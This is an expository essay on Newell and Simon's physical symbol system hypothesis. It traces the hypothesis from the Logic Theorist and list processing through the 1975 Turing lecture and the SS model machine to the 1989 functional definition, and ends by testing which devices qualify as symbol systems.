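# Newell's symbol-system hypothesis and its role in Unified Theories of Cognition

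## Where the hypothesis came from

The symbol-system hypothesis (in full, the physical symbol system hypothesis) is a claim about what kind of machine a mind is. Allen Newell (1927–1992) and Herbert Simon (1916–2001), two founders of artificial intelligence who worked together at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, stated it in 1975. By a physical symbol system they meant a physical machine that stores, builds, changes and executes symbol structures, which are arrangements of symbols such as a formula, a description of a chess position or a computer program. They claimed that anything with general intelligence, including a person, must be such a machine, and that any such machine can have general intelligence if it is large enough and suitably organised. Newell built a theory of human thought on this claim in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990).

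Hardly anyone denies that computers manipulate symbols, but people disagree about whether minds do and whether manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. Some critics hold that the brain is a network whose activity symbols describe only roughly. Others object that a machine can manipulate symbols without any of them meaning anything to it. Builders of mobile robots have argued that an agent needs few stored descriptions of the world when it can observe the world directly. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson replied that a symbol system, properly understood, already includes the senses and limbs that connect its symbols to things. *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a set of university course notes, has passages from both sides. Some also suspect that the definition of a symbol system is too broad for any evidence to count against the hypothesis. That suspicion matters more now that neural networks,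 which nobody designed as symbol systems, prove theorems and write programs.

Simon came to psychology and computing from political science, where he studied how organisations make decisions. Newell took a physics degree, gave up graduate mathematics after a year and joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) recounts that he worked there in a laboratory that studied air-defence crews in a full-scale mock-up of a radar station. The crews needed radar pictures, so Newell and a programmer, Cliff Shaw, made an IBM calculator print simulated ones on paper. They learned from this that a machine for arithmetic could produce a map. Simon, who arrived as a consultant in 1952, drew the same lesson. In November 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge describe a pattern-recognition program, and from then on he wanted to do little except build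 machines that think.

### Machines that run from a description

The theory behind that ambition was already two decades old. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol such as 0 or 1, and a control unit that is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the machine reads one square. The symbol there and the current state determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

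A machine can add one to a binary number with two rules, starting from the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. The tape 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). A machine with a longer table of rules can multiply or check a proof.

Since any such table is finite, one can write the table itself as a string of symbols and put it on a tape. Turing showed that there is a single machine, U, that can take the description ⟨M⟩ of any other machine M, followed by an input x, and work through M's steps:

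U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x)

The rules of U never change; the description on the tape determines which machine it imitates. This makes U universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can compute whatever any Turing machine can. Turing also proved that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems. The logicians Emil Post and Alonzo Church reached equivalent results from different starting points. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the lecture that set out their hypothesis, took this agreement as a reason to think that the mathematicians had captured the essentials of information processing.

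Practice lagged behind theory at first. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had only twenty registers, far too few to hold programs alongside the numbers. In the mid-1940s, engineers gave the next generation of machines enough memory for both, and a program became data that another program could copy, alter or write. Newell and Simon saw the universal machine and the stored program as the two halves of interpretation, their term for carrying out the process that a symbol structure specifies. They thought designation was still missing, because the zeroes and ones on Turing's tape did not stand for anything for the machine. If an expression designates a thing, a system that has the expression can affect the thing or behave in ways that depend on it.

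### The Logic Theorist and list processing

Designation entered computing when Newell, Simon and Shaw tried to make a machine prove theorems. Newell had started with chess, but computer memories were then too small. The three considered geometry and then settled on elementary logic, partly because, as Laird and Rosenbloom mention, Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logical axioms.

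Their program, the Logic Theorist, works backwards from the formula that it has to prove. It first looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables. If that fails, it looks for a known theorem of the form "p implies q", where q is the target, and takes p as a new problem. It can also chain two implications through a middle term. Theorem 2.01, the first that a computer proved with it, on 9 August 1956, shows the simplest case. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran a 1963 version of the program and printed its proof, which begins from the axiom

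(A or A) implies A.

Replacing A with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". The machine matches one expression against another and builds a third, without calculating a quantity at any point.

People ran the program before any computer did. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints Simon's recollection of an evening in January 1956 when he gathered his wife, three children and some graduate students and gave each of them an index card. Each person acted as a subroutine or a piece of memory. The episode matters because the same program ran first on people and then on vacuum tubes. Newell and Simon's report from that summer, *The Logic Theory Machine*, likewise specifies the system without tying it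 to any particular computer.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order, and let it use each theorem it had proved in later proofs. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute. They then erased the proved theorems and gave it only theorem 2.12, which it had earlier proved in ten seconds and one step. This time it failed. When they restored one helpful theorem, 2.03, it succeeded in fifteen minutes and three steps. People also do better when they have intermediate results and hints. They estimated that an exhaustive search would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes, so its success depended on its rules of thumb.

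From this they drew a psychological conclusion, arguing that a program is a theory of behaviour in the way that a differential equation is a theory of an electrical circuit, and that using one implies no comparison between relays and synapses. Their evidence was too weak to support this conclusion fully. Newell and colleagues admitted that they had built the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data from people, and they compared it with human solvers only qualitatively. The engineering result has held up well. In a later paper with the same title, *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) ran the hand-simulated 1956 code on a computer, probably for the first time, and it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. Moews first had to repair a routine that never stopped because it kept substituting into a variable an expression that contained the same variable.

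The more lasting invention was the programming language. Logical formulas grow and shrink unpredictably during a proof, so Newell, Shaw and Simon stored them as lists. On RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, each word of memory in a list held two addresses, which could point to an item and to the next word in the list. An item could itself be a list. An address is only a pattern of bits, but a machine can use it to reach a whole structure stored elsewhere, and this gave Newell and Simon their model of designation. They recalled colleagues asking which list finally held the bits that were the content. No list did, because the symbols led to other symbol structures. In later versions of the language, programs were also lists, so a program could in principle rewrite its own procedures, as Shrager points out. John McCarthy adopted list processing from this language for Lisp, which was the main language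 of artificial intelligence for decades.

### The 1975 statement

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award in 1975. In their award lecture, printed in March 1976, they summed up twenty years of this work in one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They defined general intelligent action as behaviour with the scope of human behaviour, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

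The hypothesis makes two claims that could fail separately. Necessity means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. A single intelligent creature or machine of another kind would refute it. Sufficiency means that any physical symbol system of sufficient size "can be organized further" to show general intelligence, so an office computer that isn't intelligent lacks only the necessary size or organisation. This claim is much harder to refute, because a failed program may only have had the wrong organisation.

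Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency came from artificial intelligence. Researchers had picked tasks that seem to call for intelligence and written programs to do them, starting with puzzles, games and scheduling and moving on to language and vision. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from merely playing legally to competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs worked at an expert's level, and that those that had to see, hear speech or move about were nowhere near human performance. Success at many separate tasks is encouraging, but it does not show that one system can handle them all.

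The case for necessity came from psychology. Experimenters asked people to think aloud as they solved a problem, recorded what they said, and wrote a program meant to go through the same steps. The program could print the subproblems it took up and the methods it tried, so the experimenters could compare the printout with the transcript. The best-known program of this kind was the General Problem Solver, which compares the present situation with the goal and picks an operation that reduces the difference. To solve AX + B = CX + D for X, a program of this sort subtracts CX from both sides to remove it from the right, then subtracts B to remove it from the left, then divides by the coefficient of X. Newell and Simon took many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms from transcripts of people solving problems, and a match with those transcripts is weaker support than a match with new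 ones. The method also suits tasks that people can talk their way through, and leaves out most of seeing and moving. Even a good match is evidence about only one species, while the necessity claim covers every possible intelligence.

Newell and Simon also argued that the hypothesis had no competitors, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This was a fair argument in 1975, but it would no longer hold once someone built a rival that worked.

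Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was an empirical generalisation and could be false. They classed it as a "law of qualitative structure", a short, general statement that sets the terms for a science before the details are known. Their first example was the cell doctrine, which holds that the cell is the basic building block of every living thing. The doctrine did not originally specify what cells contain, but it gave biologists a subject to study, and they found the nucleus and other structures by studying it. Similarly, the symbol-system hypothesis specifies the kind of machine to study for an account of how anyone plays chess, but does not provide that account. Another of their examples, the germ theory of disease, is a weaker parallel. The discovery that many diseases have no germ does not refute it, because it is only a recommendation about where to look. The necessity claim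 in the symbol-system hypothesis, however, covers *any* intelligent system and allows no exceptions.

### Results that did not add up

A law that picks out a class of machines doesn't identify which member of the class a human being is. Newell was already worrying about this before the Turing lecture. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, his commentary on a symposium of experimental psychologists, Newell (1972) praised the papers and then asked where psychology would be after thirty more years of equally good ones. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the recency effect in memory to the moon illusion. He also listed 24 either-or questions they used to explain such phenomena: nature or nurture, serial or parallel, one memory or two. Researchers seemed to expect that answering enough of these questions would lead them to the truth,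 as in the parlour game. Newell thought the questions only became less clear, until people tired of them.

One example reached Newell while he was writing. When people hear a different series of items in each ear, they find it easier to report one ear's series and then the other's than to report the items pair by pair. In 1958, Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch between channels. Hundreds of papers followed, and a new article in *Science* now proposed instead that the items fade from memory with time. Newell was confident that this article would not settle the question either.

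Newell argued that people can do the same task by different methods, depending on their goals and on what they know. An experimenter who does not know which method a person used can always explain away an awkward result by supposing a different one. Psychologists lacked a theory of the control structure, the part of the mind's fixed machinery that determines which operation comes next and so limits the methods a person can use. Newell suggested three remedies: build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study one complex task, such as chess, in full, or write a single program that takes the instructions for many different experiments and carries them all out.

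Newell spent much of his remaining career on the last of these. He came to call the fixed mechanisms of such a program, as distinct from the knowledge and goals they work on, a cognitive architecture. By the spring of 1987, when he gave the William James Lectures at Harvard, he had a candidate in Soar, a system he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. The lectures became *Unified Theories of Cognition*, which includes the symbol system of 1975 in its definition of an architecture.

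## How Newell defined a symbol system

Newell published two main versions of the definition. In 1980 he described a small model machine, SS, and showed that it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. In 1989 he and the other developers of Soar replaced the model machine with a list of functions that an architecture must provide, and *Unified Theories of Cognition* uses nearly the same list. Both versions describe equally powerful systems, but they differ on what a symbol does. In the 1980 version a symbol can stand for anything, including things outside the machine, while in the later one it only gives access to structures elsewhere in the machine's memory.

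Both versions build on the Turing lecture, in which a symbol is a physical pattern that can be part of an expression, and each occurrence of the pattern is a token. The formula "not-p or not-p" contains two tokens of the symbol p. Besides designation and interpretation, Newell and Simon set five requirements for the machine:

1. A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever.
2. For every process that the machine can carry out, there is an expression that designates it.
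3. The machine has processes that can create any expression and change any expression in any way.
4. An expression stays as it is until some process changes or deletes it.
5. The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

The freedom in the first requirement covers only single symbols. What a complex expression designates depends on its tokens and their arrangement, which is why "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events. Together, the second and third requirements let the machine write itself a program for anything it can do, because every process has an expression and the machine can build any expression. Newell and Simon had space only to list these requirements. They meant the list to put into words what people who programmed general-purpose computers, especially in Lisp, already knew.

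### The model system SS

Newell's *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980) began as a talk at the first meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. Its worked example of a symbol system, SS, has a memory, a set of operators, a control, an input and an output. Augusto's review of Newell and Simon's work, *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (2021), reproduces the diagram of SS.

The memory holds expressions. Each expression has a number of roles, which are like the labelled boxes on a form, and each role contains one symbol. An expression about a door might have one role for its position and another for its colour. The same symbol can fill several roles and can turn up in many expressions. Some expressions are data, like the one about the door. Others are programs, which name an operator and the inputs that it should work on. SS has ten operators:

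| Operator | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| assign | makes one symbol designate whatever another symbol designates | the reassigned symbol |
| copy | duplicates an expression and creates a new symbol for the duplicate | the new expression |
| write | puts given symbols into given roles of an expression | the changed expression |
| read | looks up the symbol in a given role of an expression | what it finds there, or nil |
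| do | carries out a sequence of steps in order | the result of the last step |
| exit-if | ends the sequence if the previous result matches a given expression | the previous result |
| continue-if | ends the sequence unless the previous result matches a given expression | the previous result |
| quote | passes a symbol on without interpreting it | the symbol itself |
| behave | produces the outward behaviour that an expression specifies | an expression with feedback |
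| input | takes in information from outside, as an expression specifies | a new expression, or nil |

The first four operators manage the memory, and the next three determine the order of events. *Behave* and *input* connect SS to its surroundings. Understanding the purpose of *quote* requires knowing how the control works.

The control deals with one active expression at a time. If the expression is data, the result is the expression itself. If it is a program, the control interprets the symbol in each role to get the inputs and then runs the operator on them. If an input is itself a program, the control runs that program first.

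A small example shows the parts working together. The program is an illustration in simplified notation, and not one of Newell's. It belongs to a robot with a camera and an arm, and its job is to push a door open if the door is closed. The memory contains a record of the door and the program itself:

```
DOOR:    (position: unknown)

OPENER:  (do
            (write DOOR position (input LOOK))
            (read position DOOR)
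            (continue-if closed)
            (behave PUSH))
```

LOOK and PUSH are expressions that specify what the camera should report and how the arm should move. Suppose that the door is closed. When OPENER becomes the active expression, SS goes through these steps:

1. The control starts on the first line and finds that one of the inputs to write is another operation, (input LOOK). It runs that first and gets the symbol "closed". Write then puts this symbol into the record, which becomes (position: closed).
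2. Read looks up the position in the record. The result is "closed".
3. Continue-if compares the previous result with "closed". They match, so the sequence goes on.
4. Behave sends PUSH to the arm, and the door swings open.

If the control runs OPENER again, the camera returns "open" and the write operator updates the record. This time the continue-if operator finds no match, so the sequence ends at the third line and the arm stays still. The program is the same in both runs, but the behaviour differs because one role of one expression holds a different symbol.

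Now suppose that the robot should knock on closed doors and not push them. Let KNOCK designate a program that moves the arm in the right way. One more operation changes the fourth line of OPENER:

```
(write (quote OPENER) line-4 (quote KNOCK))
```

Both quotes are necessary. Without the first, the control would run OPENER instead of editing it. Without the second, it would interpret KNOCK while collecting the inputs, so the robot would knock at once. Quote lets SS temporarily treat a program as data, so one program can revise another. The second and third requirements of the Turing lecture describe this ability.

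In the excerpts that Port selected for a university course, published as *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell calls Lisp "a close approximation to a pure symbol system". He complained that his colleagues attributed Lisp's popularity to its convenience as a tool and missed its theoretical importance.

### What designation and interpretation mean in SS

In 1980 Newell made the Turing lecture's definition of designation more exact by adding a process. X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input.

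In the example, X could be the symbol DOOR, Y the stored record and P the operator read. The operator receives only the symbol, but its result depends on the contents of the record, so DOOR designates the record relative to read. Newell described this as action at a distance. Because designation is defined relative to a process, a symbol designates nothing by itself, and the same symbol could designate different things for different processes.

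It is harder to explain how anything in SS designates the actual door, because no operator can take a symbol and access a physical object. In Newell's explanation, which Augusto quotes at length, the system first creates an expression that depends in some way on the door, for instance through a camera. Later, a program takes this expression as input and behaves according to what it records. The program's behaviour therefore depends on the door through the record, so the expression designates the door. Newell thought it remarkable that a limited ability to access structures in memory could support a general ability to designate anything.

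Under this definition, a record can designate a thing even when it is out of date. If someone opens the door just after the camera has looked, the robot will push at an open door. The record still designates the door, because the robot's behaviour depends on how the door was a moment ago. This seems right, since people can be mistaken about a thing and still be thinking about it. Some philosophers deny that this kind of dependence is enough for meaning. Their objection applies to the theory of meaning one might build on the definition and doesn't affect how SS runs.

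In interpretation, the system performs a process that an expression designates. The control does this mechanically, so no inner reader has to understand the program. *Lecture 2 Quotes* treats interpretation as more important than designation, although critics have written much more about designation. A system that can interpret expressions can work out the name of an action and then perform it. The robot could go through a long chain of reasoning that ends in either PUSH or KNOCK, and the control could carry out whichever symbol came out. Without interpretation, the reasoning would only produce more expressions.

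### Why SS is universal

Newell showed that SS is universal by having it simulate an arbitrary Turing machine. The following sketch of such a simulation uses the two-rule machine that adds one to a binary number. The sketch's details are again illustrative and not Newell's own.

SS has no tape, so each square of the tape becomes an expression with roles for the mark on it and for its two neighbours. Another expression records the position of the machine's head and its current state. The transition table also becomes a set of expressions. With the number 11 (three) on the tape, the memory looks like this:

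```
A:      (left: none    mark: 1    right: B)
B:      (left: A       mark: 1    right: none)

HEAD:   (square: B     state: CARRY)

CARRY:  (if-1: RULE1   if-0: RULE2   if-blank: RULE2)
RULE1:  (mark: 0       move: left    state: CARRY)
RULE2:  (mark: 1       move: stay    state: HALT)
```

A single program, SIM, then repeats a fixed cycle:

1. Read HEAD to find the current square and state, and read the mark on that square.
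2. Look in the expression for that state to find the rule for that mark.
3. Write the rule's new mark on the square.
4. Find the square to move to. If there is no square on that side, copy a blank one and link it to the end of the tape.
5. Write the new square and the new state into HEAD.
6. If the state is HALT, stop. If not, interpret SIM again.

Three cycles are enough for this sum:

| Cycle | Current square | Mark | Rule | Tape afterwards |
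|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | RULE1 | 10 |
| 2 | A | 1 | RULE1 | 00, with a new blank square, C, on the left |
| 3 | C | blank | RULE2 | 100 |

The result is 100, or four. SIM contains nothing about addition, so SS can imitate another Turing machine by using the same SIM with that machine's table in place of CARRY and the two rules. Every such table is finite, so SS can always hold it as a set of expressions, and copy can extend the tape for as long as the computation requires. SS can therefore compute whatever any Turing machine can. A Turing machine can also compute whatever SS can, because the memory of SS contains only finitely many expressions at any moment. The Turing machine can store them all on its tape and carry out the control's steps one by one.

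This simulation has two levels of interpretation, because the control interprets SIM and SIM interprets the table. Designation is just as necessary. Augusto points out that one machine can simulate another only if it has symbols that designate the other machine, and here those symbols are HEAD, CARRY and the rest. The simulation doesn't use behave or input, because a Turing machine has no senses or limbs.

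The proof assumes unlimited memory and concerns which results a machine can reach, however long it takes. In the sketch, SS needs about ten operations for each step of the machine it imitates. This slowdown does not affect the proof, but it could matter to an animal that has to act quickly. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, makes a similar point using the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt by researchers to agree on what a humanlike mind needs. A universal symbol system can do statistics by running a program for it. But if a mind has to do statistical and symbolic processing at the same speed, a system that takes many symbolic steps for every statistical one is too slow. Rosenbloom helped develop Soar, so this criticism comes from within Newell's own tradition.

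### What the proof adds to the hypothesis

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) concluded that symbol systems are universal computers "viewed from a different angle". In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the familiar argument that a universal machine can carry out any computation someone can specify. They meant it as a claim about how intelligent machines are built.

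These two statements are hard to reconcile. If every universal machine has the same computing power, then power cannot distinguish symbol systems from the others. A bare Turing machine can compute everything that SS can, but Newell and Simon held that the marks on its tape do not designate anything. Whatever the hypothesis adds to Turing's result must therefore concern internal organisation. Lewis (1999), in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Modeling, Symbolic*, describes the hypothesis as a reformulation of Turing's idea of computation that makes symbol processing the key requirement. One can look inside a machine for one feature that Lewis says distinguishes symbol systems, the ability to compose new structures and interpret them, including structures that denote processes the system can execute.

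The 1980 paper states the hypothesis in four parts, which UCSD's *Reading guide* tells students to learn. The first is the claim, and the other three explain "necessary", "sufficient" and "general intelligent action" much as the Turing lecture did.

Newell defined a symbol as whatever has a certain function inside a machine like SS, without mentioning words, numerals or road signs. The abstract of *Physical Symbol Systems* presents it as a hypothesis that this notion also covers the symbols people use every day. If Newell had defined symbols as the things people think and speak with, it would have been trivial to say that people use symbols. Under his definition, the claim could be false. If it is true, then people are physical symbol systems, and "by virtue of this, mind enters into the physical universe", in a sentence that Port reproduces.

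Newell did not offer SS as a model of a person. The same paper lists thirteen constraints on any mind. The first is universality, which Newell described as behaving as an almost arbitrary function of the environment. Others include working in real time, coping with errors, learning, using language and having a sense of self. By Augusto's count, the hypothesis directly addresses only three of the thirteen: using symbols, being realisable in a brain and being realisable as a physical system. SS as it stands would fail most of the rest. For example, it learns only if someone writes it a program for learning, and its design does not ensure that it will respond in time.

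### The four functions of the later version

By the late 1980s Newell was working on whole architectures, and a toy machine with ten named operators was no longer a convenient standard. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) therefore defined a symbol system by what it does. The authors also had two reasons not to define it by its mechanisms. Computer designers had found an extremely wide variety of mechanisms that work, and no particular set had proved necessary. And because brains are made of neural circuits and evolved, they probably provide the same functions in ways quite unlike a computer's.

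Newell and colleagues took the central function of an architecture to be support for universal computation. Mathematicians had already described many kinds of universal machine, including Turing machines, register machines and networks of idealised neurons, and had proved them equivalent. Newell and colleagues preferred the symbol system because it leaves open most details peculiar to one kind of machine, such as the Turing machine's tape, and because its emphasis on symbols had been useful in discussions of human thought. They chose it for convenience from equally powerful formulations, so the claim that a mind has to be organised this way needs separate evidence.

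The definition has four functions:

- **Memory** holds structures that contain symbol tokens. The system can modify these structures independently of one another, at some grain size.
- **Symbols** are patterns that provide access to distal structures, meaning structures elsewhere in memory.
- **Operations** take symbol structures as input and produce symbol structures as output.
- **Interpretation** takes symbol structures as input and produces behaviour by executing operations.

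Newell's table of the symbol system in *Unified Theories of Cognition*, which Augusto reproduces in adapted form, has the same four entries plus a fifth for capacities. These capacities are enough memory, enough symbols, and completeness in what the system can compose and interpret.

Newell and colleagues gave two reasons why memory structures must be independently modifiable. First, the world contains many things that vary separately, so a memory can record them only if its parts can vary separately too. Suppose that in the robot's memory any change to a door's recorded position also changed its recorded colour. When a green door opened, the robot could not record the new position and keep the door green. Second, links built into the memory do not change when the world does, so the system has to do extra work to get around them. The phrase "at some grain size" allows parts below a certain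 size to depend on one another, which may even speed up some computations.

Newell now describes operations only in general terms, using the form (F x₁ x₂ … xₙ), in which the system applies a function F to the structures x₁ to xₙ and produces a new structure. SS's read, write and copy all fit this form, as do many other sets of operators. The definition of interpretation is also broad, requiring only that the system turn a structure into behaviour. An ordinary computer does this through the fetch–execute cycle, in which the processor fetches an instruction, collects its data, performs the operation and goes on to the next instruction. A system could also translate a complicated program into simpler instructions beforehand, or even build a special-purpose machine and switch it on.

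The four functions include no counterpart to SS's behave and input operators. Newell and colleagues made contact with the outside world a separate function of the architecture, and this function demands more than the two operators did. Because a symbol system and the world run at different speeds, the system needs buffers to hold incoming and outgoing information. It also needs interrupts so that it can stop what it is doing when a sudden threat appears. It must learn continuously as well, because new experience arrives whether or not it has finished processing the old. They compared this to a bathtub with the tap always running, in which the outflow must on average keep up with the inflow.

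### From designation to distal access

The largest change in the 1989 version is in the account of symbols. A symbol now has to give access to a distal structure, but it does not have to stand for anything in the world. In the chapter's example, an ordinary computer, a symbol is a memory address, and a token is a particular string of bits, in a particular place, that the machine can use as an address.

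Suppose an instruction consists of a code for addition followed by the number 2041. The processor uses the code to select the adding circuit and sends 2041 to the register that controls access to memory. The memory returns the contents of cell 2041, say 17, and the processor adds 17. The instruction does not contain 17, and the digits 2041 do not resemble it. If another program later puts 30 in the cell, the same instruction will add 30. The bits for 2041 are a symbol token only because of how the machine uses them. If the processor sent them straight to the adding circuit, they would just be a number to add.

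A programmer could have put 17 directly into the instruction, but only by knowing beforehand what the computation would need. Newell and colleagues argued that in general nobody can know this, because finding out which knowledge a computation will use amounts to carrying it out. The system also cannot gather everything that might be relevant at the physical place where the processing happens, so it has to fetch what it needs when the need arises. To do this, it needs a token in the structure it is working on, a path from the token to the distant structure, and a path back for the contents. The first path may involve a search of memory, so a symbol does not have to be as direct as an address.

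Augusto applies this to a shopper who has lost the shopping list and thinks "I need a can of tomatoes". The thought includes a token for tomatoes but not everything the shopper knows about them, such as that they go into salads and ketchup. That knowledge is elsewhere in memory. If the shelf is empty, the shopper may need to remember what the tomatoes were for and what could replace them. The shopper had no reason to recall this before seeing the shelf.

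Distal access covers only part of what designation covered. In SS, the symbol DOOR gave access to a record, and the record designated a door. Under the 1989 definition, symbols still give access to records, but designating things in the world is no longer part of their function. Newell and colleagues stated explicitly that none of the four functions, "not even symbols", is the function of representing the external world. The whole system does that through its programs, senses, limbs and stored knowledge. Representation belongs partly to the knowledge level, which describes the system by its goals and what it knows about the world. The four functions belong to the symbol level below it, which describes the structures and operations that make such knowledge possible.

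This makes the definition easier to apply. One can check whether a machine has symbols in the later sense by looking for patterns that give access to other structures, without first needing a theory of meaning. But this sense is further from the ordinary use of the word "symbol", since a machine could meet the definition even if its structures referred only to one another. The definition does not explain how the system as a whole comes to represent anything. Newell and colleagues referred readers to another chapter of the same book for that explanation.

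Later work loosened the definition further. The Common Model of Cognition requires only that symbols can combine into structures, not that every symbol designates something. Rosenbloom reduced a symbol to an atom, which is distinct from other symbols and does not divide into them. Under his definition, composition, designation and interpretation are all optional, though he conceded that a system probably needs designation somewhere to mean anything or even to run. A system whose symbols lack some of these properties may also fail to be universal, depending on its details. Newell's definition is stricter because he wanted universality to follow from it.

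### The loop and its conditions

The system is universal because the four functions form a loop. Operations build symbol structures. Some of these structures specify further operations, and when the system interprets them, it builds more structures. Each round can produce the instructions for the next, so nobody has to supply the whole program in advance.

People do this all the time. Suppose someone asks a card player to count the red and black cards in a hand and then lay out whichever colour has more. The player interprets the request and counts, which produces a new structure in memory, such as one recording that there are eight red cards and five black ones. From this the player forms an instruction that nobody gave explicitly, to lay out the red cards, and follows it. If two of the red cards are stuck together, the player can make a further plan to deal with that.

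For the loop to yield every possible behaviour, Newell and colleagues added two kinds of conditions, sufficiency and completeness. Sufficiency means that the system has enough memory and symbols. Otherwise it will run out of resources on tasks with a lot of data or many intermediate results. Completeness requires complete composability, which means that the operators can construct any symbol structure, and complete interpretability, which means that any arrangement of operations can have an interpretable structure. A player piano has neither, since it plays from a paper roll but cannot punch a new one, and no roll can make it do anything except play notes. Newell and colleagues also counted reliability as part of completeness, because a system that sometimes loses its memories or performs the wrong operation will not always produce the behaviour that its structures specify.

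Real systems never meet these conditions perfectly. Newell and colleagues thought limits on memory mattered little, since an organism's life is also finite and it will never face most of the tasks that would exhaust its resources. Gaps in completeness are harder to judge. A system may make up for a missing ability indirectly, just as error-correcting mechanisms can get dependable results from undependable parts. In general, they expected a system to lose flexibility gradually as its failures became more serious. But universality is the limit of flexibility, and they acknowledged that no theory described systems that come close to that limit without reaching it.

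## Which systems the definition admits and which it excludes

The 1989 definition requires memory, symbols, operations and interpretation, and one can check almost any device for these four functions. For now, this report assumes that every machine has as much memory as it needs, since no real machine would pass otherwise.

An ordinary stored-program computer easily qualifies, because Newell and colleagues drew the four functions largely from the history and theory of such machines. A Lisp interpreter also qualifies, although it is a program. It keeps lists in memory, and a name in a list gives access to a value or procedure stored elsewhere. A Lisp program can build the list (+ 2 3) as data and then pass it to the interpreter's evaluating function, which returns 5. The physical system is the computer that runs the interpreter, and it has symbols at two levels, the machine's addresses and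 Lisp's names.

A production system consists of a working memory and if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to cross the road and the light is red, then wait". On each cycle, the system finds a rule whose conditions match the contents of working memory and carries out its actions, which add or remove items. Items in working memory give access to a rule by matching its conditions. The definition allows symbols to work through a search like this, so the system doesn't need addresses. Whether it can interpret symbols depends on its rules. Some sets of rules can read a plan in working memory and carry out its steps. A set that only sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous cannot, so it doesn't meet the definition, even though other rules running on the same machinery would.

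The definition also admits some Turing machines and excludes others. It excludes the two-rule machine that adds one to a binary number, which has a memory and operations, because no mark on its tape gives access to another structure or specifies an operation. It admits the universal machine U, whose tape has marks that do both. When U imitates a machine M, it keeps a record of M's current state and searches the description ⟨M⟩ for the rule that applies to that state. The search is a slow form of distal access, and carrying out the rule is interpretation.

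Newell wrote in 1980 that designation is at the heart of universality. Wells, in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, a doctoral thesis on Turing machines and the mind, objects that the two must be distinct. A machine that checks whether brackets balance may have to reach marks at any distance along its tape, but it can only check brackets. The objection is sound, because access to distant structures does not make a machine universal unless some of those structures can direct what it does. This supports the decision to list interpretation separately.

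### Devices that fall short

The definition excludes a simple mechanical thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The thermostat stores something in a loose sense, because its dial stays where it is set. But it contains no structures made of tokens, so the other three functions have nothing to operate on.

A basic pocket calculator comes closer to meeting the definition because it stores numbers and performs operations on them, but it lacks symbols and interpretation. A 7 in its memory is only a quantity, and nothing the user stores can make the calculator carry out a sequence of operations. Many calculators contain a small processor that does interpret instructions, but the manufacturer has fixed the program and the user cannot add to it. Whether the definition admits such a calculator therefore depends on whether the system being judged is the processor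 or the calculator as sold. The definition admits a programmable calculator in either case.

A lookup table pairs every possible input with a stored answer. The input gives access to the answer, which is roughly what a symbol does, but the answer gives access to nothing further. The definition excludes the table because it has no operations for building new structures and no interpretation. But the control of a Turing machine is also a lookup table, with a row for each combination of state and mark, and it becomes universal if it has the right rows and a tape to write on.

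A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile and a push locks it again. The turnstile's state carries some information about the past, but the definition requires structures that can change independently of one another, and the state "locked" has no parts that could do so. According to Wells, a Turing machine separates its control from its memory, while a finite automaton uses the same states for both.

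A connectionist network computes by passing activation along weighted links between simple units, and training usually sets the weights. In a feedforward network, activation travels only from input to output. Once the weights are fixed, processing one input has no effect on the next, so the network has no memory it can write to and cannot store an instruction to follow later. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, complicate this because they take their own earlier output as input. In a recurrent network, the links form loops, so activation can persist. Whether such a network meets the definition depends on its weights and on how precisely its units hold their values.

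| System | Memory | Symbols | Operations | Interpretation | Symbol system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lisp interpreter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Production system | yes | yes, by matching | yes | with suitable rules | with suitable rules |
| Universal Turing machine | yes | yes, by search | yes | yes | yes |
| Turing machine that adds one | yes | no | yes | no | no |
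| Thermostat | no | no | no | no | no |
| Basic pocket calculator | numbers only | no | on numbers only | no | no |
| Lookup table | fixed entries | in part | no | no | no |
| Small finite automaton | one undivided state | no | no | no | no |
| Feedforward network, fixed weights | none it can write to | no | transforms its input but keeps nothing | no | no |
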